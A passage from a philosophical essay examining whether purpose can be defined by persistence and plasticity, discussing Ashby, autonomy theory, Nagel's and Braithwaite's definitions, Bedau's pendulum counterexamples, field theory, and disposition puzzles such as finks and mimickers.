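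The homeostat lacks this capacity because its relay responds to a magnet's position and ignores its direction of movement. A magnet at 40 degrees that is swinging outwards triggers nothing, while one at 50 degrees that is already swinging back may trigger another change. An engineer could correct this by adding a velocity sensor, and many ordinary controllers already respond to how fast an error is growing. Adaptivity is therefore a kind of control that a machine can have, and Di Paolo's case for purpose depends on combining it with self-production. The system must regulate its distance from the limits of its own existence.

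Autonomy theorists call such an existence *precarious*. Di Paolo later defined the term to mean that each process in the network would run down without the support of the others, even if outside conditions stayed the same. A person's liver cells, for example, die soon after the heart stops, whereas the homeostat's magnets would last just as long on a shelf as in the machine.

### Where the limits come from

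Tom Froese and John Stewart applied this idea to Ashby in *Life After Ashby* (2010). They argued that ultrastability explains how a system gets back within its limits but not where those limits come from. Ashby set the homeostat's limits himself, but nobody sets them for a cell, which produces the membrane that must not burst. Froese and Stewart also traced some weaknesses in the original theory of autopoiesis to Ashby's influence.

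Jonas and the autonomy theorists are right about the machine. Their criticism is less damaging to Ashby's account of animals, because he expected experimenters to discover an animal's essential variables, not to choose them. But he had no general explanation of why animals have these variables and torpedoes apparently do not.

A small calculation shows how self-production can supply a limit. Let *x* be the amount of a catalyst that helps to make more of itself and also breaks down:

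d*x*/d*t* = 5*x*²/(1 + *x*²) − 2*x*.

When *x* is 2, production and breakdown are both 4, and the amount returns to 2 after a small disturbance. Production and breakdown also balance when *x* is 0.5, but below that the catalyst cannot replace itself fast enough and dwindles to nothing. So 0.5 is a survival limit, which exists because the catalyst has to keep producing itself, not because anyone set it. The basin has no such limit, since it refills even from empty.

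However, the calculation also helps Ashby's side. The equation has two stable states, at 2 and at 0, and the survival limit is the border between the starting amounts that lead to each. Ashby's defenders can therefore describe staying alive as remaining within one more region of stability, without mentioning need.

An autonomy theorist will say that what matters is how the region comes about. A bridge also has a region of stability, bounded by the load that would break it, but unlike a cell, it does nothing to produce that region. This is a real difference in how the parts of cells and bridges depend on one another, but it takes a further argument to show that one kind of dependence involves purpose.

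According to *Beyond Control* (2026), some supporters of the enactive approach regard purposiveness as its core, while others expect a mathematical analysis of dynamical systems to replace talk of purposes. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, requires an account of agency to pass two tests, which he calls causal location and explanatory indispensability. Autonomy theory seems to do well on causal location, because it identifies the processes that make up an agent. It is less clear that it passes the test of indispensability, because the word "need" may not explain anything about the catalyst that the equation leaves out.

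### Responding to a need

An organism can have a need without responding to it. High levels of radiation are bad for people, for example, but people cannot sense them. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) uses this example to separate the processes that establish what is good for an organism from those that make it act accordingly. It proposes that a norm guides behaviour only if the organism responds, in the present, to differences between better and worse. Doing the beneficial thing by accident or because of past selection is not enough. The organism does not have to be conscious or have a goal fixed in advance.

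By this standard, autonomy theory is incomplete. *The Challenge of Normativity* discusses a model that Xabier Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert published in 2014, in which a self-sustaining set of chemical reactions needs food. For any state in which the reactions are failing, one can calculate how much more food would make them viable again. The simulated individual does well because it always moves towards more food, but its designers added that tendency separately, so the chemistry that determines what is good for it has no influence on where it goes.

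Some real bacteria steer in a similar way. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutants of *Escherichia coli* that cannot use the sugar galactose still swim towards it. They respond to galactose whether or not it benefits them. Other bacteria steer partly by the state of their own metabolism, so a connection between steering and metabolism is possible. But if *E. coli* swims towards sugar for its own benefit, the reason is probably that doing so helped its ancestors, and autonomy theorists want to explain purpose without relying on ancestry.

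### Goals within a life

Even an organism that responds to its needs has many goals that the need to survive does not explain. Barrett, who co-wrote *The Challenge of Normativity*, says the enactive approach derives only "proscriptive" norms, which rule things out, from the limits of survival. A falcon's need to avoid starving, for example, does not determine which pigeon it chases.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), Barandiaran and Rama try to connect particular goals with self-maintenance. They suggest that an animal maintains a way of behaving as well as a body. A habit strengthens itself through use. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, they say, but habits that depend on one another can together amount to an identity, which the animal's actions may support or undermine.

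Goals form a network within this identity, and some serve as means to others. In one of their examples, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. There is none in the refrigerator or the pantry, so he tries a shop and then a café. After finding the drink, he goes back for the glass. The drink matters to him because he associates it with comfort and being among friends. A robot fetching the drink for somebody else would search in much the same way. On their account, the guest's goal is his own because of its place in the life he maintains.

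Barandiaran and Rama accept the cybernetic criterion, compensation, as necessary for goal-directed behaviour but not sufficient. They hold that such behaviour must begin in relation to a goal, be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method, and end in a way that is sensitive to success or failure. They reserve the word "persistence" for trying again after a failure.

Barandiaran and Rama test the account on a mistake that babies make. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy in place A, and a baby of eight to twelve months finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds' delay, the baby reaches for A again. For Barandiaran and Rama, the error is a mismatch between the baby's reaching, which repetition has tied to A, and the goal of getting the toy. This makes it an error by the baby's own standard, so they do not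 have to mention natural selection or the experimenter's expectations. The explanation is convincing, but it depends little on the need for self-maintenance, because the baby's interest in the toy would be enough.

A more serious objection is that organisms pursue ends that kill them. A worker bee that stings a person usually dies, and the salmon that Ashby set aside dies after spawning. Barandiaran and Rama have a good answer for some human cases, such as a hunger striker, who may be preserving what she stands for at the expense of her body. Spawning is much harder to describe as preserving the salmon's identity, because the habits that make up its way of behaving die with it.

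Nahas proposes that agents pursue a way of life, which includes the many activities of a whole life cycle. This accounts for the salmon, but on this view an organism's purposes no longer come from its need to continue existing. An autonomy theorist could also argue that the salmon's offspring continue the same self-maintaining organisation. But the need would then belong partly to the lineage, whereas Jonas's argument was about the individual.

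Jonas does not need the claim that every purpose serves a need. He could hold that only beings with needs have purposes, but that they can also have purposes that work against their needs. The salmon is not a counterexample to this weaker claim. But need would then determine only which things can have purposes, and something else would have to determine what a given creature is trying to do. For the salmon, the obvious evidence is its persistence in heading upstream past weirs and waterfalls.

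### A machine with needs

If needs depend on how a system is organised, a machine might have them. Suppose someone fits the homeostat with a fuse that destroys it when a magnet stays beyond 45 degrees for a minute. The machine's existence now depends on its own activity, so on a literal reading of Jonas's argument it has a need. Autonomy theorists can reply that the fuse makes the machine fragile but not precarious in their sense, because the homeostat still does not produce its own parts, and they would not run down if the rest of it stopped.

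*The Challenge of Normativity* describes a laboratory system that comes closer. Researchers put metal beads in a thin layer of oil and apply a high voltage (26,000 volts in one experiment). After about 40 seconds the beads form a branching tree. The tree repairs itself when damaged, moves towards sources of energy and changes shape to get around obstacles. Like other structures of this kind, it depends on a continuous flow of energy. The researchers suggested that it follows the norm "behave so as to persist".

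But the tree's formation coincides with a sharp rise in the rate at which the system produces entropy, roughly the rate at which it dissipates energy. *The Challenge of Normativity* therefore raises the possibility that the system tends towards faster dissipation and that the tree survives only as a means to it. An autonomy theorist has a simpler objection: the system does not make the beads it is composed of.

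A robot could meet this objection by mining ore and making all its own parts, including the tools that make the parts. If it would fall apart within a month of stopping work, it would be precarious. Many autonomy theorists could accept that such a robot had purposes of its own. Maturana and Varela left open what an autopoietic system is made of, and Huffermann argues that an agent need not, in principle, be a biological individual.

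The robot would show that a designed thing can have its own purposes, so having a maker does not by itself disqualify the torpedo. It also raises the question of how much self-production purpose requires. A robot that fits spare parts from a warehouse does not make everything it needs, but neither do people, who have to get vitamin C from food. Autonomy theorists need to explain why this dependence matters for the robot but not for people. They could point out that people build and renew the tissues that use the vitamin, whereas the robot only installs what someone else has made. That is a reasonable place to draw a line, though machines could approach it gradually.

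### More tenacious, or only its own?

These authors use need to explain why a pursuit belongs to the system that carries it out, not to argue that need makes the pursuit more persistent. Di Paolo requires an adaptive system to counteract dangerous trends in some circumstances, but does not say it must do so better than a machine. Barandiaran and Rama even treat endless repetition after failure as evidence that behaviour is not directed toward a goal.

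Jonas came closest to a claim about tenacity in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He thought an animal needs desire to keep a distant thing attractive while it makes the effort to reach it. This was a claim about animals, and he did not say that a machine would need desire to keep going. A missile that follows its target until its fuel runs out is more tenacious than a falcon that tires and breaks off the chase, but for Jonas only the falcon was trying to catch anything.

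## Is persistence enough? The problem of marbles and pendulums

Persistence is so common that one can doubt it is enough for purpose without accepting Jonas's view of life. If someone pushes a marble up any side of a bowl, it rolls back to the bottom every time. Hardly anyone thinks the marble is trying to get there. The philosophers who made the cybernetic definition precise knew about such cases and looked for a further condition to exclude them.

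### Braithwaite's and Nagel's definitions

The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite presented his version in a presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, *Teleological Explanation* (1947), and returned to it in his 1953 book *Scientific Explanation*. For a system in a given state, each set of circumstances it might meet leads to one chain of events, and only some of these chains reach the goal. The sets of circumstances under which the system would reach the goal make up what Braithwaite called its *variancy*. If the variancy has more than one member, the system is plastic. For example, a rat in a maze is plastic if it would reach the food whether only the left passage or only the right one were open.

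Andrew Woodfield objected that definitions of this kind make anything plastic if we describe it finely enough. Suppose a rat finds the food only when it starts from the north door. It would still find the food if one molecule in its fur were somewhere else, and that makes two sets of circumstances. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, replies that we must describe the beginning and the end in equal detail. If we describe everything molecule by molecule, the two meals also differ, so the rat has not reached one end in two ways. The reply works, but it makes plasticity depend on how different the circumstances are, not just on how many we can list.

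Ernest Nagel's definition, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), concerns how the parts of a system compensate for one another. As Tugby reconstructs it, the states of the parts together determine whether the system has some property G. When the system has G, a *primary variation* is a change in one part that would make the system lose G if the other parts stayed the same. The system is "directively organized" towards G if, after any primary variation within a certain range, its parts change in a way that preserves or restores G. Nagel treated changes in the surroundings in the same way. He did not specify what mechanism makes the parts compensate.

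Nagel's main example in his 1977 lectures was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992) simplifies this to a system with two parts, kidneys that remove water from the blood and muscles that release water into it. Suppose, in invented units, that the muscles release 5 units an hour and the kidneys remove 5. On a hot afternoon, sweating takes another 2. If nothing else changed, the blood would lose 2 units every hour. But the kidneys slow down to 4 and the muscles speed up to 6, so the water level holds steady (6 − 4 − 2 = 0). If the muscles can release at most 8 units an hour and the kidneys can stop completely, the system can make up for sweating of up to 8 units an hour, but beyond that the blood begins to dry out.

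By 1977 Nagel was describing such behaviour as plastic and persistent. It is plastic because the blood can return to 90 per cent from above or below, with different contributions from the kidneys and muscles. It is persistent because the system adjusts, within limits, to whatever would move the blood away from that level. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, reports that Nagel also used persistence to reject the biologist Ernst Mayr's proposal that a process is goal-directed if a program controls it, such as the one in an organism's genes. Nagel answered that the knee-jerk reflex has a program but no goal, because it does not persist. If someone holds the leg down, the reflex doesn't raise it another way.

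### Why the marble passes

The marble is plastic because it reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and persistent because it returns when someone flicks it away. Similarly, a pendulum slowed by friction settles at its lowest point again after a gust of wind sets it swinging.

The resemblance to a controller can be exact. If we fill a suitably curved bowl with syrup, the marble creeps towards the centre, losing a fixed fraction of its distance every second. If it starts 8 centimetres away and the fraction is one half, its distance falls to 4, 2 and then 1, just as it did with the simple error-correcting controller. A slight tilt of the bowl shifts the marble's resting place, as a steady current shifted the controller's. So a record of the marble's movements, even one that includes its responses to pushes, need not differ from a record of a steering device's.

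Bedau calls anything that settles into a steady state an equilibrium system. Some equilibrium systems are goal-directed, including the one that regulates water in the blood. The problem is to find a condition that includes this system but excludes the marble and the pendulum.

Kodaj thinks the problem doesn't arise, because the marble is not persistent. If someone glues barriers inside the bowl to make a maze, the marble gets stuck, whereas a rat would go round them. But persistence always has a limited range. A thermostat gets stuck too if someone cuts off the gas. The marble compensates for pushes but not for walls, so it is persistent within a narrow range. Some equilibrium systems even get round walls. Kodaj says that a waterfall has no goal because a dam at the top of the cliff would keep the water from the pool below. But if the end is lower ground rather than that pool, the dam only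 delays the water, which rises until it spills over the top or round the side.

Another reply is that a persistent system is goal-directed only if people take an interest in the state it maintains. Bedau objects that there would then have been no goal-directed systems before there were people, and that organisms nobody ever discovers would have no goals. Someone who cared deeply about whether a marble returned to the bottom of its bowl would also thereby give it a goal, which seems absurd.

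### Independent variables and the Watt governor

Nagel's own solution, adapted from Sommerhoff, was to require that the variables controlling the system be independent. Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. A pendulum seems to fail this test. If a one-kilogram bob hangs 30 degrees from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its path with a force of about 4.9 newtons, and the laws of mechanics allow no other value at that angle.

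He contrasted this with the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle from which two heavy balls hang on arms. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it runs too slowly, the balls drop and the valve opens. Once someone disconnects the governor, its arms can hang close together or far apart however fast the engine runs. The spread of the arms and the speed of the engine depend on each other only because an engineer connected them, whereas a law of nature links the pendulum's angle and the force on it.

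Nagel wrote that no *known* law connects the speed with the spread, which seems to make purpose depend on what physicists know. According to Suppes, Nagel did not think this was unacceptable. Nagel had already pointed out in 1961 that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and that later physicists reclassified them. He left open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others has any objective basis. But a governor surely does not lose its goal when physicists discover such a law. It would be better to say that the condition concerns the laws there are, known or not, and that we can be wrong about which systems meet it.

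### Bedau's counterexamples

Nagel did not make clear which variables must be independent of which others. Bedau tried six versions of this independence condition and argued that each of them fails.

The simplest version requires that at least two independent variables govern the system. This excludes an ideal pendulum but not one that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature. Temperature and gravity are independent, and both affect how the bob moves. A pendulum under a drifting balloon also meets the requirement, because air pressure determines how high the balloon floats, and gravity weakens slightly with height. Neither seems to have more of a purpose than an ordinary pendulum. Most real pendulums meet the requirement too, since something besides gravity, such as air resistance, usually varies.

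But temperature and air pressure do not push the bob back. So we might require two independent *restoring* forces, like the kidneys and the muscles. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to the centre, but adding the magnet doesn't give the pendulum a goal.

One could reply that the restoring forces must be coordinated, and that gravity and magnetism merely act side by side. But this requirement would also rule out Nagel's own example. The kidneys and muscles each respond directly only to the amount of water in the blood, so they are no better coordinated than gravity and the magnet.

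Another approach is to require that the disturbance be independent of the restoring force. This excludes these pendulums, because the further a gust moves the bob, the harder gravity pulls it back. But it also excludes the blood, because the more water someone drinks, the faster the kidneys remove it. Any system that compensates for disturbances will fail this test, because compensating means making the correction depend on the disturbance.

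Nagel therefore revised the condition in 1977 to require that the disturbance and the correction be independent *apart from* the balance that the system itself brings about. The governor meets this condition because taking the governor apart removes the balance. Bedau objected that a marble in a bowl meets it too. If someone shatters the bowl, a push no longer produces a force that brings the marble back, so this balance also depended on how the parts were arranged.

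The philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggested that in a goal-directed system, the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. To show that complexity is not enough, Bedau imagined a steel bob that hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet. He coupled this pendulum to a second one, put everything in a chamber without gravity, powered the magnet from a distant waterfall, and made the chamber's temperature depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The resulting system is complicated but seems to have no goal.

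These arguments show that Nagel's condition was too loose, but the last two are less decisive than Bedau thought. An engineer can unhook the governor, leave the engine and the steam valve in place, and set the valve by hand to any opening at any speed. The force on a marble in an intact bowl can't be set separately from the marble's position, because breaking that connection means destroying the wall that provides the force. The body resembles the engine in this respect. In one form of diabetes insipidus, the kidneys are healthy but the pituitary gland does not release enough of the hormone that makes them hold back water, so the patient passes large amounts of urine even when his blood is short of water.

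This suggests that a purposive system must have a link between deviation and correction, and that this link must be able to fail while the things it connects still work. The condition is close to the 1943 requirement of negative feedback, which also excludes marbles. Tugby finds it hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent in Nagel's sense.

Bedau's elaborate pendulum doesn't refute this proposal, because the complications he added, such as the traffic on the bridge, have nothing to do with where the bob is. If a sensor measured the bob's position and switched on whichever of several magnets would pull it back, many people would say that the device was keeping the bob at the centre. Bedau could insist that it still has no purpose unless it does somebody some good.

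### Bedau's diagnosis: value

Bedau concluded that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom is of no value to anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a pendulum comes to rest whether or not anyone benefits. He proposed value as a necessary but not sufficient condition for having a goal. He also allowed the condition to be met if a suitable person only believed or intended that the system would be of value, so a useless machine can still have a goal.

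Bedau tested the diagnosis by making the marble useful without changing how it moves. He imagined an animal whose organ of balance contains a marble-like object resting in a bowl-like one, and a surveyor who puts a marble in a bowl on a table to see whether the table is steady. In both cases the marble has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system, because its behaviour helps the animal or the surveyor. Bedau considered the objection that the complexity of the larger system matters, not the benefit. He replied that a complicated solar system could also contain a marble in a bowl, and neither the solar system nor the marble would have a goal.

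The comparison is not quite fair, because when Bedau added a beneficiary he also added control by error. An animal that uses the marble to keep its balance must have nerves that detect where the marble is and muscles that right its body when the marble moves. The surveyor also reacts to what he sees, perhaps by wedging a table leg. The solar system has nothing like this. The example therefore cannot show whether the beneficiary or the control by error made the difference.

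Goals that benefit nobody are a more direct test. Kodaj describes a man who, for no particular reason, sets out to count the blades of grass in his garden. The counting is clearly goal-directed, and it need not be good for him or anyone else. Kodaj adds that someone might think of human history as directed towards catastrophe, a goal with negative value. He meant both cases as objections to a stronger thesis of Bedau's, that the heart beats in order to circulate blood only if it beats *because* this contributes to something good. But the man in the garden is a problem for the weaker diagnosis too. Bedau could say that the man must see some value in finishing the count. But if the only evidence for this is that he keeps counting, "value" just means that he has the goal, and it no longer explains why he has it.

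A greylag goose is a harder case for Bedau's appeal to value. When an egg rolls out of her nest, she pulls it back with her bill, correcting it each time it slips to one side. She will do the same with a golf ball, which does her no good and which she presumably doesn't judge to be valuable. Bedau's best answer is that rolling things back to the nest usually helps geese, even if it doesn't help this one now. That is plausible, but then the value belongs to a kind of behaviour over many occasions, and whether this particular movement is goal-directed depends partly on what happens to other geese at other times.

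The disagreement is clearest in the case of the accidental thermostat, the metal strip that keeps a rock at a steady temperature. On Bedau's view, the strip has no goal because nothing benefits from what it does. Suppose that bacteria later settle in the rock and thrive because it stays warm. The strip's effect now has value, although the strip works exactly as before. Bedau can still deny that the strip has acquired a goal, since he did not claim that value is sufficient for one. But he must say that the arrival of the bacteria supplies something that goal-directedness requires, and a defender of Nagel will see no reason to believe that.

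The diagnosis also needs an account of value that does not already depend on purpose. Bedau says that something is good for a plant if it promotes the plant's own interests, whatever people think of the plant. A whirlpool in a draining bath needs a flow of water to continue, but the water is not good for it, because it has no interests. Autonomy theorists ground this difference in the needs of self-maintaining organisms. One could also define a thing's interests as the ends it naturally pursues, but then value and purpose would each help to define the other. Bedau thinks that such definitions could still be informative, but someone unsure whether the whirlpool has a purpose could not use them to decide.

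### Letting the marble in

Those who want a definition of purpose that doesn't appeal to value can accept that the marble has a goal, though to a very low degree. The marble returns only from inside its bowl, whereas a missile can follow a target that twists and turns over several miles. Braithwaite and Nagel already thought that plasticity and persistence come in degrees. Rosenblueth and Wiener, according to Tugby, seem to have been willing to count such simple things as purposeful in 1950, when they gave a weighted roulette wheel and a magnetic compass as examples.

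Nagel objected that if almost every process is goal-directed, the term is superfluous because it distinguishes nothing. That doesn't follow, because goal-directedness could come in degrees. Every object has a temperature, but the concept is useful because some objects are hotter than others. This reply needs a scale that ranks things sensibly, and the size of the disturbances they withstand is not enough for that. The Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit through disturbances that would destroy any missile, so by size alone the Earth would rank as more goal-directed than a missile. The scale would also have to reflect the variety of disturbances, which raises the question of how to measure persistence.

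If we accept this reply, then even with a good scale we could use the definition only to measure how much purpose a thing has, not to decide whether it has any. A critic who thinks a marble has no purpose at all will think this defines something else, perhaps robustness.

### An independent supply of energy

A stricter reply uses the 1943 paper's category of active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy for what it does. Pushing a 5-gram marble 2 centimetres up the side of a bowl takes about a thousandth of a joule, and the marble returns using only the energy supplied by that push. A furnace, in contrast, burns fuel to replace the heat that escapes through an open window. Perry had required a reserve of energy for the same reason.

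This requirement excludes the marble and the simple pendulum, but it admits other things that seem just as purposeless. A table-tennis ball hovers in the upward stream of air from a hair dryer and drifts back if nudged sideways. The ball and dryer together have a supply of energy that does not come from the nudge. The requirement also excludes some good controllers. On certain yachts, a wind vane steers the boat. When the boat swings off course, the wind tilts the vane, which twists a paddle in the water. The passing water then pushes the paddle sideways, and the paddle moves the rudder. The vane keeps the boat at a steady angle to the wind, as an electric autopilot can, but it is passive by the 1943 standard because all the energy comes from outside.

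These cases differ in how the energy is released, not in who owns it. The hair dryer blows equally hard wherever the ball is. In the yacht, a small deviation directs a much larger force, and in the house, a small drop in temperature starts the furnace. We could therefore require that the deviation control energy it does not supply. This requirement fits well with the idea of a link that can fail on its own.

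The drawback is that the definition of purpose now specifies a type of mechanism, which Sommerhoff and Nagel had avoided. It also still includes things that nobody would ordinarily call purposeful. When a rocky planet with oceans warms up, rain and carbon dioxide react faster with its rocks. This removes carbon dioxide from the air, so more heat escapes and the planet cools. When the planet becomes too cold, the reaction slows and volcanoes gradually restore the gas. This can happen without any life, so anyone who adopts the revised definition has to accept that a dead planet is directed toward a certain range of temperatures.

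### Direction from a surrounding field

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock look for the source of direction outside the system. On their *field theory*, a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger field that guides it. A summary at Duke University gives the example of a homing torpedo, whose field is the sound that spreads out from the target ship. The torpedo can start anywhere within the sound, which explains its plasticity. Wherever it strays within the field, the sound can direct it back, which explains its persistence. Chemical gradients guide the cells in an embryo in a similar way.

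Field theory adds an explanation to Nagel's description, but it doesn't obviously exclude the marble, which moves inside the Earth's gravitational field. In *Freedom and purpose in biology*, McShea (2016) offers a way to rank such cases. He argues that persistent and plastic behaviour arises when a thing is partly free to wander and partly directed by its field, with the two in "a delicate balance". A marble in a smooth bowl has little freedom, so it might rank low. But a well-made torpedo also wanders less than a badly made one, and it would be odd if better steering made it less goal-directed. McShea could avoid this problem by counting only the capacity to wander, but he would then need to explain why a marble that rolls freely on a table lacks that capacity in its bowl.

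The more serious difficulty is that a field does not determine a goal. A torpedo that attacks noisy ships and an underwater drone that avoids them may move through the same field of sound. Their wiring makes one approach and the other retreat, as Rózsahegyi argued about machines that seek or avoid a lamp. Field theorists accept that internal parts matter. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) grants that a beetle using polarised light to move away from a dung pile could not do so without its visual system and motor controls. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, likewise use fields alongside mechanisms. But if the same field can serve opposite goals, it seems more accurate to locate the direction in the relation between the field and the mechanism.

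The theory is also vague about what a field is. The John Templeton Foundation's *Purpose, Agency, and Field Theory*, which describes a research project, says more work is needed on what counts as a directing field and how fields direct things. Sound and chemical gradients are clear cases, but it is much less clear what field surrounds a person who wants to become a doctor. McShea, in *Recent Research*, calls applying the theory to human wants speculative.

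### How far ahead a system looks

Some researchers who work with the free-energy principle grade goal-directed systems by *temporal depth*, which is how far into the future a system's model covers consequences. The principle treats living things as if they predicted what their senses will register and acted to make the predictions come true. The predictions come from a *generative model*, which represents how events in the world, including the system's own actions, produce what it senses. A cat that anticipates where a mouse will be in two seconds has a little temporal depth, and a person saving for retirement has a great deal. A marble has none, since its next movement depends only on its present position and speed and the slope beneath it.

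This puts people above marbles for a reason unrelated to value. However, we have to know whether a system has a model, and its behaviour may not reveal that. The falcon's steering rule, for instance, needs no forecast. The test also depends on what counts as a model. Even a fixed list of responses would qualify under Conant and Ashby's weak definition.

Temporal depth and persistence also don't always occur together. Someone may plan a ten-year project in detail and abandon it at the first difficulty, while a simple controller with no model of the future corrects its errors for decades. An ordinary thermostat responds only to the present temperature, so it would have the same temporal depth as the marble, although the cybernetic definition was meant to explain what thermostats have in common with animals.

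## Is persistence necessary? Goals that are missed or given up

People often have goals without persisting toward them. A woman may set out to learn Greek and stop halfway through the alphabet. If she meant to learn it when she opened the book, defining purpose as persistence may leave out some purposes, even if the definition can exclude the marble in its bowl, which persists but seems to have no goal.

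### Scheffler's two difficulties

Israel Scheffler raised two such difficulties for Braithwaite's definition by plasticity in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958) and again in a 1963 book. He imagined a dog in a cave, pawing at a closed door. The dog is presumably trying to get out. But if nobody ever opens the door, it never gets out by any route, so an observer has no successes from which to infer its goal. Lowell Nissen, whom Tugby quotes, called such definitions "trial and success" theories and complained that they ignore "the large amount of behavior directed to goals never reached". A machine with undamped feedback, which repeatedly overshoots its target, raises the same problem.

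The problem is worse if the goal does not exist. A chemist may spend years looking for an element that does not exist. There cannot be several routes to such an element, and it cannot send the signals that the 1943 definition requires. The point about signals seems to apply only when the goal is an object, though. If someone sets a thermostat to 30 degrees in a house that the furnace cannot heat above 22, the gap of at least 8 degrees keeps the furnace running. So control by error can be directed toward a state that never comes about. It is less clear what would correspond to that gap in the chemist's search.

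Scheffler's other difficulty arises if we stop requiring success. Suppose a cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole. We would say that the cat is after a mouse, but its crouching fits other goals equally well, such as catching a bird or getting a bowl of cream. Tugby gives the example of a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep. He may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and since nobody came, nothing that happened settles which. If having a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour, and the pattern is the same for several goals, then there is no fact about which goal the baby had, even one we could never discover.

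Kodaj replies to a related objection. A rat that reaches its food always touches it with its snout first, and perhaps always defecates afterwards, so a definition by persistence might count these as goals too. Kodaj answers that touching the food is part of feeding, and that an experimenter could prevent the defecation and see that the rat still goes for the food. The rat's heart also beats whenever it eats, but it beats whatever the rat does, and he thinks we can disregard such general conditions. This reply works for things that accompany a success, but it doesn't help with the cat, because the mouse and the cream are alternatives and the cat gets neither.

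### What the cat would have done

The natural repair is to define a goal by what the system would do, as Sommerhoff had done in his own way in 1950. The cat is after a mouse if it would have chased and caught one that came out of the hole. The dog is trying to leave if it would have gone out when someone opened the door. These conditions do not mention goals or intentions, so the definition still explains purpose in other terms. Tugby thinks this is probably the best chance for a definition of that kind, but he gives several cases in which what the system would do does not match its goal.

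Suppose that the moment a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would put down some salmon, which the cat much prefers. The cat would turn to the salmon and let the mouse go. So it is false that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, even though it is crouching there to catch one. Tugby's version has a dog in a cave with a deep freeze outside. If the door opened, the dog would feel the cold on its nose and stay in.

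Nothing blocks the cat's way to the mouse in this story. The salmon gives the cat a new goal, which is different from defeating its attempt to catch the mouse. The case is still a problem for the definition, which makes whether the cat is hunting now depend on something irrelevant, namely whether its owner has salmon ready in the next room.

Nissen had used similar cases against Nagel in 1981. In one, a person wants to unlock a door but would abandon that goal once they saw how intimidating the lock looked. In the other, a person wants to lift a heavy weight but would quickly pull a muscle and be unable to continue, though they would still want to lift it. Both people start with a goal, but neither would reach it.

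Nagel could point out that persistence only covers some range of disturbances. The person at the door might walk around a chair in the hall, find the light switch in the dark, and go back for a forgotten key, but she would still give up at the lock. If the lock always looks the same, she would not open the door in any circumstances, and the counterfactuals fit someone whose goal was to go and look at the lock. That is wrong, because her goal was to open the door, and considering a wider range of disturbances does not correct the error.

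The philosopher Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that systematically misses its target and so usually wounds its prey without killing it. The bird persists as much as any other, but towards the wrong outcome. Even if its goal is to kill, what it does and what it would do in other circumstances both suggest that its goal is to wound.

The example depends on details that Tugby's summary leaves open. If the bird attacks again whenever wounded prey tries to escape, wounding does not end the attack, so by Russell's first mark wounding is not the goal. A definition that took account of when the bird stops could then give the right answer. If the bird flies off after each wounding and shows no further interest, it is much less clear that the bird was trying to kill. Ehring can stipulate that it was, but someone who defines goals by behaviour has no reason to accept the stipulation.

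### The parallel with fragility

Tugby noticed that these cases closely resemble a set of puzzles about *dispositions*, properties such as fragility and solubility that concern what a thing tends to do. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin showed what is wrong with defining a disposition by what would happen in a test, such as defining a fragile glass as one that would break if struck. On this kind of definition, an electrical wire is live if current would flow into a conductor that touched it. Martin imagined a device, an "electro-fink", that cuts off the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until something touches it, yet no current would flow. Similarly, an inventor could connect a fragile glass to a device that toughens it the moment a hammer lands. Philosophers call such an interference a *fink*. The salmon acts as a fink, because the event that should reveal the cat's goal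 also removes it.

In 1997 David Lewis proposed a repair, which is to ask what the glass would do if someone struck it *and* it kept, for long enough to break, the internal structure that makes it fragile. For the cat, we would ask whether it would catch the mouse if it kept certain present physical and psychological properties for the next minute or so. A cat that kept its present interest in the hole would ignore the salmon. The same condition helps with the person at the door, who would keep her resolve, and with the lifter, whose muscle would stay intact.

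The repair is harder to apply to cats than to glasses. We cannot hold all of the cat's properties fixed, because a cat that did not change at all could not pounce. We have to hold fixed only the properties that keep it pursuing the mouse, and it isn't clear how to choose them without already knowing that it is pursuing the mouse. Adding "provided that its goal does not change" would be circular, since "goal" is the word we are trying to define.

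Some interferences also leave the underlying properties unchanged. A pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a runaway chain reaction, but boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing the radiation, without altering the uranium itself. This kind of interference is called an *antidote*. Ehring's bird would be a similar case if its prey cast strange shadows that disoriented it, because the bird would miss despite keeping all its own properties.

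A *mimicker* produces the outcome in a thing that lacks the disposition. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes a noise when struck, which annoys a man nearby so much that he tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, so it wrongly counts as fragile under the simple definition. Scheffler's bowl of cream raises the same problem for the definition of purpose. The cat would go after cream if a bowl appeared, so cream wrongly counts as a goal of its crouching.

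### Leaving out the obstacles

One way to deal with all these cases is to say that the behaviour would have reached the goal if there had been no obstacles. Woodfield considered a clause of this kind on Braithwaite's behalf, although he did not hold the theory himself. But it is hard to say what counts as an obstacle. A list would have to include salmon, cold weather, ugly locks, weak muscles and odd shadows, and it would never be complete. If an obstacle is instead anything that prevents the outcome, the clause means only that the cat would catch a mouse unless something stopped it.

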